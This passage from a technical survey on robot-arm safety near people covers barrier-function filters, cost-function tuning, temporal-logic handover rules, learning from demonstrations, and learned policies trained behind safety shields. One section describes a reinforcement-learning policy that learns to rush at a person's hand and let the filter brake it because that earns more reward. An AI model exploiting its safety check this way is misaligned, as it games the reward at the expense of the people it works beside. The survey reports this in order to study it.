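An h that measured only the present distance would have this second problem. An arm that is 0.1 metres from a person and approaching at 1 metre per second needs 0.2 metres to stop if it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. Its h would still be positive, although a collision was already unavoidable. In a similar simulated example, Lin and colleagues doubled the gain when the optimisation no longer had a solution. This briefly restored a solution, but the object still left the safe region. It did so even when it braked as hard as possible from the start. They fixed the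 problem by subtracting the braking distance from h.

Parma and colleagues' h includes the braking distance, so it avoids this problem when the person stands still, but not when the person keeps walking towards the arm. Even a stationary arm would then have to back away at walking speed to keep the gap above 0.25 metres, and an arm bolted to a bench can soon retreat no further. At that point, no gain can prevent h from becoming negative. Fujii and Pham's rule avoids this difficulty because it requires only that the arm be stationary when a person reaches it.

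Constraints can also conflict with one another. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that optimisation-based filters may have no solution when safety and motor limits conflict. If the person has a hand on each side of the gripper, moving the gripper away from one hand brings it closer to the other, and the tube may block the remaining way out.

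Kim simulated a robot among 20 moving obstacles, using a model in which the robot could change speed instantly. Adding a barrier-function filter to the basic controller cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 19.4 to 10.8 per cent. Kim attributes the remaining collisions partly to constraints that became incompatible and partly to the filter acting only at intervals.

If no command satisfies all the constraints, Parma and colleagues' path-bounded controller drops the barrier condition and brakes as hard as the motors allow. The target on the path also stops. If braking takes the arm outside its tube, the controller widens the tube to include the arm's current position and then only lets it shrink. Normal motion resumes when the arm is back within the original tube.

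If the software fails to find a solution within the 2 milliseconds available, the controller repeats the previous command. This happened in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, which would be about 30 times in 15,000 seconds. A single repetition matters little, since an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels only 2 millimetres in 2 milliseconds. Several in a row would be more serious if they happened just as someone reached in.

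Checking in advance that braking will work is a stronger safeguard than braking after the constraints have failed. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, describe the backup set method, which permits a command only if a prepared fallback controller could still bring the system to a known safe set. The fallback must stay within the limits of the motors or brakes from the start. SARA shield's failsafe trajectories apply a similar idea, without relying on a single prediction of the person's movement.

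Parma and colleagues' solver was written in Python and ran on an ordinary desktop processor, so an installation would presumably still need a separate safety function to stop the arm. The team used a combined radar and camera sensor as a second check on the person's position, and they note that sensors certified to track people in real time are starting to reach the market.

### How the controller trades speed against the path

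When several commands are safe, the path-bounded controller chooses between them using a cost function with four weighted terms, which penalise position errors, velocity errors, acceleration and any reduction in the speed factor. An automatic search set the weights and the gain γ to favour fast progress with few tracking errors and safety violations. The weights then stayed fixed. Parma and colleagues regard this as a limitation and plan to adjust the weights according to h while the arm is moving.

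The position term multiplies squared deviations by 1,080, and the speed term multiplies them by 88.92. Running at half speed therefore adds a penalty of 88.92 × 0.5² = 22.2, the same as turning one joint 0.14 radians, or 8 degrees, away from its planned angle. If that joint is at the base and the gripper is one metre away from it, the gripper moves 14 centimetres off the path. The separation rule does not determine whether a deviation of that size is acceptable to avoid a slowdown.

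The tube should rule out large detours, but its published width is 4.43 radians (about 254 degrees) in either direction for the first two joints and more for the others, which would hardly restrict the arm. The unit may be a misprint for degrees. If radians is correct, the arm stayed near its path because of the cost function and because it could slow down.

A 14-centimetre detour could take the cup from the edge of the laptop to above the keyboard. The cost function would penalise it the same as a 14-centimetre detour over bare bench.

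## Writing intended behaviour as a cost function: a user study with a robot arm

A designer who wants the arm to carry water around the laptop has to put that preference into the cost function.

Designers usually start by choosing features, which are quantities the planner can calculate for any motion. Examples are the length of the path, how close the arm comes to the person, and how many metres of the path lie above the laptop. Designers give each feature a weight, and the planner minimises the weighted sum. They then watch the arm move and adjust the weights until the motion looks right.

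### One weight on several benches

Take a cost function with two features:

cost = length of the path + w × metres above the laptop

Suppose the direct path for the cup is 1.2 metres long, and 0.3 metres of it cross the laptop. If w is the weight on distance across the laptop, this path costs 1.2 + 0.3w. A path around the laptop is 0.2 metres longer and costs 1.4. The planner takes the detour when 0.3w is greater than 0.2, so w must exceed about 0.67. The designer tries a weight of 1, sees the cup go around the laptop, and stops adjusting.

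On a second bench, a shelf stands next to the laptop and the detour adds 0.6 metres, so the planner takes the detour only if w exceeds 2. With a weight of 1, the direct path costs 1.5 and the detour 1.8, so the planner sends the cup over the keyboard.

The designer could raise the weight to 5. The planner would then accept any detour that adds less than 1.5 metres.

| Length added by the detour | Weight needed | Path with w = 1 | Path with w = 5 |
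|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | More than 0.67 | Around | Around |
| 0.6 m | More than 2 | Over the laptop | Around |
| 1.2 m | More than 4 | Over the laptop | Around |

On the third bench, the arm doubles the length of its path to avoid the laptop. That may be sensible with a full cup, but the arm would do the same with a dry sponge, because the cost function doesn't account for the load. The designer could replace the second feature with one that counts only the metres travelled above the laptop with an open container of liquid. The software would then need information about what the gripper is holding.

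The table also compares only two paths per bench. Suppose that on the first bench a third path crosses 0.1 metres of the laptop at one corner and adds 0.05 metres of length. With a weight of 1 it costs 1.35, less than either of the others, so the planner chooses it. The full detour becomes the cheapest path only when w exceeds 1.5. A designer would probably discover this by watching the arm cross the corner.

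### Tuning each scene separately

Adjusting one set of weights for several benches is frustrating because a change that corrects the motion on one bench can spoil it on another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tests an alternative in which people tune the weights for each scene separately and software combines the results. The paper uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

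In the main study, 60 people recruited online set the cost function's weights for a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm. Each scene contained a table, a vase and a person in a different arrangement. The four features depended on the gripper's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Participants moved a slider for each weight, ran the planner (TrajOpt) and compared the result with a target motion on the screen. The researchers had generated the target from weights they kept hidden.

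Every participant chose weights in two ways. In joint design, they looked for one set of weights that suited all the scenes. In independent design, they saw one scene at a time and chose separate weights for each. Another 30 people did the same with five grid worlds, simple maps whose coloured squares stand for different kinds of terrain.

Ratner and colleagues measured how long people took and asked how easy they found the process. They also calculated regret in new scenes, meaning how much worse the robot's motions were than the best possible ones, judged by the hidden weights. Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4 per cent less time, led to 69.8 per cent less regret and was rated 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. In the grid worlds the average rating more than doubled, from 2.35 to 5.49, so the improvement with the arm must have been smaller. It was about 36 per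 cent if the 84.6 per cent figure is a plain average of the two studies.

### Combining the separate weights

Averaging the weights people choose for different scenes would not work well. If a designer picks a weight of 1 for the first bench and 3 for the second, the average is 2, which leaves the detour and the direct path tied on the second bench.

Ratner and colleagues instead treat each choice as evidence about the designer's true weights. What counts is the motion that a choice produces, so picking 1 on the first bench suggests that the true weight is above 0.67, and doesn't suggest that it is near 1. In terms of costs, their model of the designer is:

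P(chosen weight | true weight) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the resulting path under the true weight)

The constant β describes how reliably the designer picks weights that lead to good paths. On the second bench, a chosen weight of 3 leads to the detour. If the true weight were 1, the detour would cost 1.8 and the direct path 1.5. If we set β to 10 for illustration, the designer would then be about 20 times (e³) less likely to pick 3 than to pick a weight that leads straight across. Choosing 3 is therefore strong evidence against a true weight of 1. It fits a true weight of 4 well, since the direct path would then cost 2.4.

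The software multiplies the evidence from all the scenes. On another bench, for example, the detour might add 1.5 metres and the designer might let the cup go straight across, which implies a true weight below 5. If the designer makes almost no mistakes, the benches together place the true weight between 2 and 5. If all values were equally likely at the start, the average of the remaining ones is 3.5.

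The planner then uses that average, which minimises the expected cost when the cost function is a weighted sum but ignores how uncertain the weights still are. Ratner and colleagues mention risk-averse planning as an alternative. With four weights, the calculation also needs much more computation, because evaluating the model requires planning motions for many sampled sets of weights.

This inference alone could have explained the better results, so Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the weights from joint design. Regret was still significantly lower with independent design in both studies. Working on one scene at a time therefore seems to help people choose better weights.

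### When the advantage shrinks

Three follow-up experiments, each with 80 people, varied the grid worlds. Independent design did best when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two kinds, the choice was easy with either method. With all five, people had to balance every feature on each map, as they do in joint design, and the two methods performed about equally.

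Independent design was significantly faster with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although it still led to less regret and was easier to use. When only a narrow range of weights produced the target motion on each map, the reduction in regret was no longer significant. Over all three experiments, independent design took 25.7 per cent less time and led to 43.6 per cent less regret, which were smaller benefits than in the main studies.

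A more serious limitation, which Ratner and colleagues acknowledge, is that participants copied a motion they could see. A designer has to decide what the motion should be, including whether a detour of 1.2 metres is worth making. The researchers also supplied the four features, which were certain to be sufficient because the target motions were generated from weights on those same features. Other tasks need different features. For example, no setting of the four sliders would make the arm keep a cup level. The study therefore shows that people can find weights more easily one scene at a time, but it doesn't test whether they can find the right features.

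### What gets harder as tasks grow

Designers routinely leave features out, often for good reasons. *A Hybrid Task-Constrained Motion Planning for Collaborative Robots in Intelligent Remanufacturing* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner for taking old products apart next to a person. It searches for the shortest gripper path that avoids the person, without accounting for the gripper's orientation. In the paper's example the arm carries screws to a container, so tilting the gripper may do no harm, but the same planner could spill a cup of water.

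The number of possible features also grows faster than the number of objects. With ten objects on a bench, the arm could carry any one of them over any of the other nine, giving 90 combinations. Most are harmless, but someone has to identify the harmful ones.

Many tasks also depend on the order of steps. Suppose the arm should put a lid on the cup before carrying it past the laptop. If it carries the cup first and fits the lid afterwards, the total path length and time may be the same. The cost function can distinguish the two orders only if it includes whether the lid was on when the cup passed the laptop.

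Switching between contact and no contact causes a different problem, because a penalty for coming close to objects helps while the arm carries a part through the air but works against the task once the arm has to push the part into a slot. Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, divide tasks into phases that end when the robot makes or breaks contact, and use a stiffer controller for moving through the air than for some of the phases in contact. This approach depends on the robot recognising each change correctly. When they tried a policy for one door lock on a taller one, the key touched the surface too early, the approach phase ended in the wrong place, and the robot failed in all 20 attempts.

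Other conditions concern people. If the arm hands a part to someone, it must not let go until they are holding it. A penalty for early release would not be enough, because the planner could still choose to release early if that saved enough time.

### Stating the condition in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements about the order and timing of events. It adds operators such as □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. A version called signal temporal logic applies these operators to measured quantities and can attach time limits, such as "within ten seconds". *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) gives an example of one formula that specifies the order of several tasks, a deadline and obstacle avoidance.

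The handover condition is:

□(offered → (¬released U held))

The formula means that whenever the arm offers the part, the gripper must stay closed until the person holds the part. A planner can treat this formula as a hard constraint.

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) describes a check of one such condition, that a robot never hands an object to a person who isn't ready. The robot judged readiness from the person's gaze and location and the pressure on the object. The condition held with probability 1 in a mathematical model of the system. That result covers only the robot's decisions in the model, so a real robot could still misjudge where someone is looking.

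The formula is short, but the designer has to think through several cases before it is usable. For example, the person may never take the part. The operator U requires "held" to become true eventually, so if the person walks away, the robot violates the formula even though it did nothing wrong. Designers can use a weaker "until" that drops this requirement, but then the arm may hold the part indefinitely.

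The designer could add a time limit, but that also needs care. In the experiment described in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), the gripper opened when a person pulled with at least 3 newtons, or automatically if nobody had pulled that hard within ten seconds of the robot's request to take the object. Opening the gripper automatically breaks the handover condition if nobody is holding the object at that moment. Putting the part down on the bench would be safer, but the designer has to specify where.

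### Deciding when someone is holding an object

The designer also has to define "held" in terms of something the robot can measure. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) compared three definitions. Twelve blindfolded people each received ten objects per definition, drawn from a set of 30. Three experts judged from video whether the person had a firm grasp when the gripper opened.

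| Condition for release | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| The person exerts more than 1 newton in any direction | 67.5% |
| The person lifts with at least 80% of the object's weight, and at least 0.5 newtons | 65.0% |
| The person resists small movements both up and down | 97.5% |

The first rule often released an object as soon as it touched someone's hand. The second failed with both heavy and light objects. A one-kilogram part weighs 9.8 newtons, so the person has to lift with 7.8 newtons, and someone who holds it firmly without lifting never gets it. A toothbrush weighs so little that 0.5 newtons is enough, so a light touch from below can trigger the release.

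The third method moves the object slightly and measures how the person's hand responds. A hand resting underneath resists only downward movement, while a firm grasp resists movement in both directions. The gripper opens when the software estimates a 99 per cent probability that the person can support half the object's weight and push back in both directions with at least 0.5 newtons of force. The method works only for rigid objects, and a strong sideways push can make its estimate wrong.

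Participants didn't clearly prefer the definition of "held" that prevented nearly all early releases. They gave it a usability score of 63.5 out of 100, compared with 67.9 for the 1-newton rule, and one said it sometimes took too long to check. Li and colleagues regard the scores as comparable, but people may still enjoy using this definition less.

### How a correct-looking formula goes wrong

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal-logic rules to check simulated robots in kitchens and at tables. One rule, which has the same form as the handover condition, forbids a robot from releasing an object into a cabinet until the object is fully inside. Another requires a robot that has grasped an object to hold it stably until release.

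Taken literally, the grasping rule gives the wrong result in two cases. If the recording ends while the robot is still holding the object correctly, no release has occurred, so the robot violates the rule. If the object slips out of the gripper and lands on the table, the signals can look like a release, in which case the robot satisfies the rule. Huang and colleagues replaced the rule with two others. One checks that the object stays firmly attached while the robot holds it, and the other checks that the end of each grasp was a deliberate release.

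They had to make similar repairs throughout. Their ten readable rules became 20 working ones, built from 52 basic conditions such as "grasped" and "released". The repairs seem to have worked, because a human reviewer agreed with all 100 verdicts in an audit of recorded demonstrations. But the checks rely on exact positions and contacts from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate these from its sensors, which would introduce further errors.

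A planner cannot detect that a formula misrepresents the task, so if the formula is wrong it will pursue the wrong task, as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out. The same review notes that planning with temporal logic is computationally demanding. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner that builds its behaviour directly from a formula, and claims that this behaviour is correct only with respect to the formula, the real objects that its symbols refer to, and the actions in the model. For example, if "held" means a force of 1 newton, the robot can satisfy the handover condition and still drop the part.

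Software can do some of the writing. *STeP* (2026), for example, turns an instruction in ordinary language into a signal temporal logic formula, but the designer still has to check that the formula matches what they intended.

### Showing the robot instead

Someone who can't choose a numerical cost for moving a cup near a laptop can still pick up the cup and carry it around the laptop. Many researchers therefore argue that demonstrations can convey what people find hard to write down.

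Laha, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinate Invariant User-Guided Constrained Path Planning*, present a planner that needs one demonstration and no cost function. It works as follows:

1. A person guides the arm through the task by hand, and the software records a sequence of gripper poses. A pose is a position together with an orientation.
2. The software expresses each pose relative to the final one.
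3. Given a new goal, it rebuilds the whole sequence relative to that goal.
4. The arm moves from its current pose to a point some way along the copied path and follows the path from there.

If D_i is a recorded pose, D_n is the last one and G is the new goal, the copied pose is:

D′_i = G · D_n⁻¹ · D_i

The planner uses screw interpolation to move between two poses A and B. Any change of pose is equivalent to rotating about some axis and sliding along it, like a screw. The planner performs a fraction τ of both at once, which gives the pose A(A⁻¹B)^τ. If the cup is upright at A and at B, the rotation between them must be about a vertical axis, so the cup stays upright on the way without a separate instruction to keep it level.

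Laha and colleagues state that if two neighbouring poses satisfy a constraint, the motion between them does too. This is true for keeping a cup upright, but not for every constraint. For example, two poses can lie on either side of the laptop while the motion between them crosses the keyboard. The recorded poses are usually close together, so the risk is greatest when the arm joins the copied path. Laha and colleagues suggest joining it 20 to 70 per cent of the way along, which discards the demonstration before that point.

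The planner also preserves only the path's position relative to the goal. Suppose a person carries the cup from left to right and curves around the laptop. The next day, the goal is 0.3 metres further to the right, but the laptop hasn't moved. The whole copied path shifts by the same distance, so the cup crosses the laptop in a straight line and then curves around an empty part of the bench.

The same property is an advantage for pouring, because the cup should tilt at a particular place relative to the glass, and the goal moves with the glass. In the experiments, a Panda arm poured water, stacked blocks and put books on a shelf, with one demonstration per task. The pouring demonstration also worked for a two-armed Baxter robot. Users had to supply the new goals and the positions of all obstacles. Laha and colleagues report computing times but no success rates, so it is unclear how often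 the method works.

### Working out the limits behind a demonstration

More recent methods try to identify the constraints that shaped a demonstration, so that a planner can apply them in a new layout. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, do this from video that includes depth. Their software tracks points on each object and assumes that the demonstrator moved the objects as little as possible without violating the unknown constraints.

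Under that assumption, the cost function favours a direct path, so wherever the path curves, it must be touching a limit that prevents a shorter route. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions express this balance mathematically, and the best solution of a constrained problem normally satisfies them. The software searches for the limits under which the demonstrations come closest to satisfying these conditions, and discards any limits that the demonstrations never touch. If a cup passes an obstacle at a minimum distance of 0.25 metres and the path curves there, the learned limit is 0.25 metres.

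In one test, a seven-joint KUKA arm learned to carry a cup around an obstacle without tilting it more than 30 degrees. It kept to the learned limits and reached the goal in all 1,000 simulated trials and all five real ones. The learned distance from the obstacle was off by 3 centimetres in simulation and 4.5 centimetres on the real arm. The software also used a video of a person pouring to identify when carrying ended and pouring began, so the upright limit applied only before and after pouring.

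These are good results for tasks whose limits fit the method's assumptions. One assumption is that the demonstrator was nearly optimal, so someone who stays farther from the laptop than necessary out of habit would teach the arm a limit that is too strict.

The designer also chooses the types of constraint in advance, and that choice can change the meaning of a demonstration. Suppose the software learns that the cup must stay at least 0.25 metres from the centre of the laptop. The arm may then carry the cup over the keyboard at a height of 0.3 metres if the software measures distance in three dimensions, but not if it measures only horizontal distance. A person who carried the cup around the laptop at a low height has given no evidence about which distance they meant.

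Qiu and colleagues themselves report other ambiguities. The software can recover the weights of a cost function only up to a common factor, but this is harmless because doubling all the weights leaves the best path unchanged. A more troubling ambiguity arose when the robot had to tie a simulated rope in a knot. The software compared three possible sequences of stages and chose the correct one, but the errors for the two wrong ones were only 0.7 and 1.2 per cent larger, so a little more noise might have changed the answer.

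### What the arm can find out for itself

A robot can resolve some ambiguities by touch. If a person slides a part along a straight line, the part could be in a rail, which prevents sideways movement, or on a flat surface, which allows it. Li and Brock have the robot repeat the motion and push sideways halfway through. If it meets resistance, the software treats the constraint as a rail.

With the taller door lock, the researchers added corrections from a person. After one correction, which guided the key to the keyhole, the robot succeeded in seven of ten attempts with the lock in one position and eight of ten in another. After a second correction, which showed the robot how to wiggle the key, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. The experiments relied on stickers to help the camera recognise objects, on dividing the demonstration correctly into phases, and on thresholds the researchers had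 set beforehand.

The arm can detect a rail by probing because the rail resists its movement. The air above a keyboard offers no such resistance, so even repeated probing there wouldn't reveal that the person wants the arm to keep the water away.

*Shades of Success* (2026) compares several successful demonstrations, treats whatever stays consistent across them as a constraint, and leaves the rest free. For instance, people always line up a peg with its hole, but they put a cube down at various angles. This method can turn habits into requirements. If everyone happens to carry the cup with its handle towards them, the direction of the handle becomes a constraint.

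More varied demonstrations would help, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a way to choose them. The algorithm selects start and goal positions where a new demonstration should most reduce uncertainty about the constraints. The tests included a real seven-joint arm.

The same idea, applied to the weight for the laptop, would mean asking about the benches where the person's answer is least certain. One demonstration of a 0.2-metre detour is consistent with every weight above 0.67, and also with a strict rule never to cross the laptop. If earlier answers have placed the weight between 2 and 5, the most useful new bench is one where the detour adds 1.05 metres, because the person's choice there shows whether the weight is above or below 3.5. But an algorithm that varies only the start and the goal would never ask the person to carry a sponge,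 so it could not learn that the arm may carry a sponge along the direct path.

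## Learned robot behaviour under a safety filter

Qiu and colleagues' software learns limits from demonstrations and passes them to a planner. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action without a planner.

Researchers can't tell from a learned policy's network weights where it will send the arm, so they pair the policy with a safety filter such as SARA shield. The policy learns the task, and the filter determines whether the arm carries out each action. The filter doesn't depend on the task, so engineers can retrain the policy without proving the filter safe again.

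### Reinforcement learning behind a shield

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, a number the engineers define. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely. Early in training the actions are close to random, which would be dangerous next to a person.

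In 2022, Thumm and Althoff presented what they describe as the first provably safe use of this kind of learning to control a robot arm around people. Every 200 milliseconds, their policy outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each of the arm's six joints. The software multiplies each number by 0.4 radians and adds the result to the joint's current angle. The resulting nearby posture is a short-term goal. An ordinary trajectory planner plans a motion that reaches it and stops, and the shield checks that motion every 4 milliseconds, or 50 times per action.

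The arm's joints move at up to 2 radians per second, so a joint needs at least 200 milliseconds to move 0.4 radians. This means a new goal can arrive before the arm has stopped at the old one. With much smaller steps, the arm would stop after every action.

The reward was −1 for every action until the arm reached its final target, and 0 when it got there. Random movements seldom reach a target, so the algorithm also learned from each failed attempt by treating a posture the arm had reached as the target.

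Thumm and Althoff trained the policy in simulation, next to a recording of a person who walks up to a table and uses a wrench. The target was random in one task, and the person blocked the shortest route in the other. The table compares training with and without the shield and includes only collisions in which the arm was moving.

| Task | Measure | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
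| Random target | Attempts with a collision | About 20% | 0 |
| Random target | Attempts that reached the target | About 65% | About 65% |
| Person in the way | Attempts with a collision | Nearly all at first, later about 25% | 0 |
| Person in the way | Reaching the target | Did not learn to | Learned to go around the person |

With the shield, about 10 per cent of the random-target attempts ended when the simulated person walked into the stationary arm. Another 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

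The second task shows that a filter can help a policy learn. Without the filter, a collision ended the attempt, so the policy rarely got past the person and had little chance to explore the rest of the task. The filter stopped the arm and let the attempt continue. But both tasks used the same recording of a person's movements, shifted by up to 20 centimetres and started up to a second late. The policy may have learned where this person goes, and the recorded person could not react to the arm.

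### How a filter changes what the policy learns

A policy can learn to rely on the filter. The reward above falls by 5 for each second that passes, because the robot takes five actions per second. Heading straight for a person's hand and waiting one second behind it therefore loses 5, while a detour that adds two seconds loses 10. If the typical wait is shorter than two seconds, the policy gets more reward by driving at the hand and letting the filter stop the arm. This is safe, but a worker would see an arm that repeatedly rushes towards them and brakes.

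In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) warn that a policy trained with a filter may perform badly without it. If the filter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, both actions lead to the same result and reward, so the reward doesn't teach the policy to prefer the safe one. They consider this acceptable as long as the filter always runs.

Adding the filter only after training causes a different problem, called chattering. The policy keeps outputting a forbidden action, the filter keeps blocking it, and the robot jerks back and forth. In a test with a small drone, a policy trained without the filter followed its course poorly once the filter was switched on, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly.

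The replacement action also affects how quickly the policy makes progress. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two common choices, a random safe action and an action from a failsafe controller. A random action may take the arm away from its target, while a failsafe controller may leave it standing still. In both cases the policy can go a long time without making progress.

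When the safety filter replaces an unsafe action, the learning algorithm must record either the action the policy proposed or the one the robot carried out. Some algorithms can learn only from the policy's own choices, so they need the proposed action. Others can record the filter's safe action and treat it as an expert's demonstration, but then the data don't show what happens when the policy proposes an unsafe action.

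Despite these problems, a filter need not lower the performance that a policy can eventually reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for a perfect filter, which lets every safe action through unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. An action is safe here if the robot can still avoid failure forever afterwards. The core of the argument is short:

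1. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter never changes them. The best result with the filter is therefore at least as good as that policy's.
2. Whatever a policy proposes, the robot carries out only safe actions. The best result with the filter therefore can't be better than the best safe policy's.

The two results must be equal if the same filter runs during training and use. However, real filters used near people are imperfect. SARA shield, for example, rejects some safe motions, and the best motion may be among them. The theorem also assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, but workers change how they move as they get used to a robot.

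Newer methods take the same approach. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and trains the policy through the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses one filter for training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. Both methods learn the filter as well as the policy, so the filter can only approximate the perfect one in the theorem.

### Reducing the number of stops

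Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes is the obvious way to discourage reliance on it, but Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the penalty hard to tune. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention made no difference, while a penalty of 0.1 made the policy avoid interventions above all else and perform much worse at the task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had better results on their drone with a penalty that grows with the square of the correction, so small corrections reduce the reward only slightly.

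Thumm and colleagues instead add a check before the arm starts each action. This check covers the whole action plus braking, while the shield covers only the next short step plus braking. If an action fails the check, the software either tries random alternatives until one passes or looks for a safe position close to the policy's original target. The shield still checks each short step as the arm moves.

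In a simulated task next to a moving person, the shield stopped the arm in 2.5 per cent of steps, or ten times in a 400-step attempt. Random replacement and choosing a nearby position each cut this to about 0.25 per cent, or one stop per attempt. Choosing a nearby position slightly reduced performance, while random replacement did not. In the navigation tasks, random replacement worked less well because it often failed to find a safe alternative.

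The tenfold reduction applies only to stops. Replacing an action also overrides the policy, and the extra check probably rejects more actions than the shield because it looks further ahead. A worker sees the arm move more smoothly, but the policy may still propose unsafe actions as often as before.

### Learning which object to fetch next

A policy can also reduce conflicts by choosing a task located away from the person. *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation* (Liu, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) combines a learned task planner with a conventional motion planner. The person and the robot clear twelve blocks off the same table, and the robot takes six.

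1. The software divides the table into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and marks which cells contain blocks and which contain the person's arms.
2. The policy picks a position on the table, and the robot is assigned the nearest remaining block.
3. The motion planner finds a path to the block and keeps checking whether the person's arms obstruct the next part of it. It computes a new path only when they do.
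4. The policy receives a reward for a completed pick, minus penalties for choosing a blocked position, for each new path the planner had to compute, and for the distance between the chosen position and the block.

The learned policy only chooses which block to use. The motion planner handles movement near the person, and the policy learns from the planner's feedback which parts of the table to avoid. Replanning less often is useful in itself, because Liu and colleagues found that frequent replanning made paths longer and planning failures more common.

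After about 800 simulated training attempts, the policy had fewer failed picks and fewer new paths than any of three simple rules: pick at random, follow a fixed order, or take any accessible block. Each method had 20 runs. The policy also did best when the simulated arms moved at random over the whole table. In that case there is no crowded area to learn about, so its advantage probably came from reacting to where the arms were at that moment.

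None of the three rules selected blocks for being far from the person. Faroni and colleagues' planner does something similar without training, by estimating the delay on the way to each object. A comparison with such a planner would show whether learning is needed here. The motion planner treats the person's arms as obstacles at their current positions and doesn't guarantee that the robot can stop before the arms move into its way, so it would still need a safety filter in a workplace.

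### When a filter pushes a robot into unfamiliar positions

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the sponge into the basket", and output robot motions. They usually learn by imitating recordings of people steering the robot through the task. Each output is normally a short sequence of actions, called a chunk.

A policy trained by imitation has learned only from the situations its demonstrators got into. If a filter pushes the arm aside, the arm may end up in a position that no demonstration covers, and the policy's next actions can be useless. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real arm. In every run, an obstacle blocked the direct path, and the filter used a control barrier function to steer the gripper around it.

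All the policies learned from 200 demonstrations per task. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

| Demonstrations | Filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | Off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths | On | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | On | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
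| Paths around an obstacle | On | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

Without the safety filter, π0.5 got the sponge into the basket in 30 per cent of runs, hitting the obstacle each time. The filter prevented every collision but reduced the success rate to 5 per cent. Varied demonstrations restored most of the lost performance, even when the demonstrators had no obstacles to avoid.

The robot still needed the filter after the same demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80 per cent of sponge runs after varied demonstrations and in 65 per cent after demonstrations around an obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent. The obstacles in these tests did not move, and the filter protected only the gripper, so the results are better evidence of task performance under a filter than of safety around people.

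### Learned policies next to people

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that keeps the arm out of unfamiliar positions by keeping it on the policy's path. The filter turns each chunk of actions into a smooth trajectory, then uses SARA shield's method to slow or stop the arm along it. The policy receives joint angles and images but no speeds, so its inputs are much the same whether the arm moves slowly or quickly.

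The tests used a real arm in three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took others from the same table, taking a block from a person's hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. One policy was a small vision-language-action model (VLA). The others were diffusion policies, which also imitate demonstrations but are each trained for a single task.

| Policy and task | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time in violation without filter |
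|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, sorting | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Diffusion policy, handover | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| VLA, handover | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Diffusion policy, feeding | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With the filter, no violations occurred. A violation means that the arm could have hit the person with too much energy, so people would have been hurt less often than the last column suggests. The limits were strict. For feeding, the team used the limit for an eye, 0.001 joules, which would require an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms to stay below about 2 centimetres per second. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

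In the sorting task, the team also tried a control barrier function that moved the arm away from the person. The arm succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when it braked on its path. Parma and colleagues, by contrast, found that an arm got more done when it could leave its path than when it could only slow down. The results probably differ because Parma's controller always had a path to return to, whereas a policy trained by imitation may not be able to get back.

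Braking also works well in the sorting task because the person soon moves away. If someone rests an elbow in the robot arm's path, the arm waits, like the retimed arms described earlier. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work. The varied demonstrations of Huang and colleagues look more promising for such obstacles.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras build a three-dimensional map of occupied space. The software uses this map to compute a function that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. A filter uses that function as a control barrier function 150 times a second.

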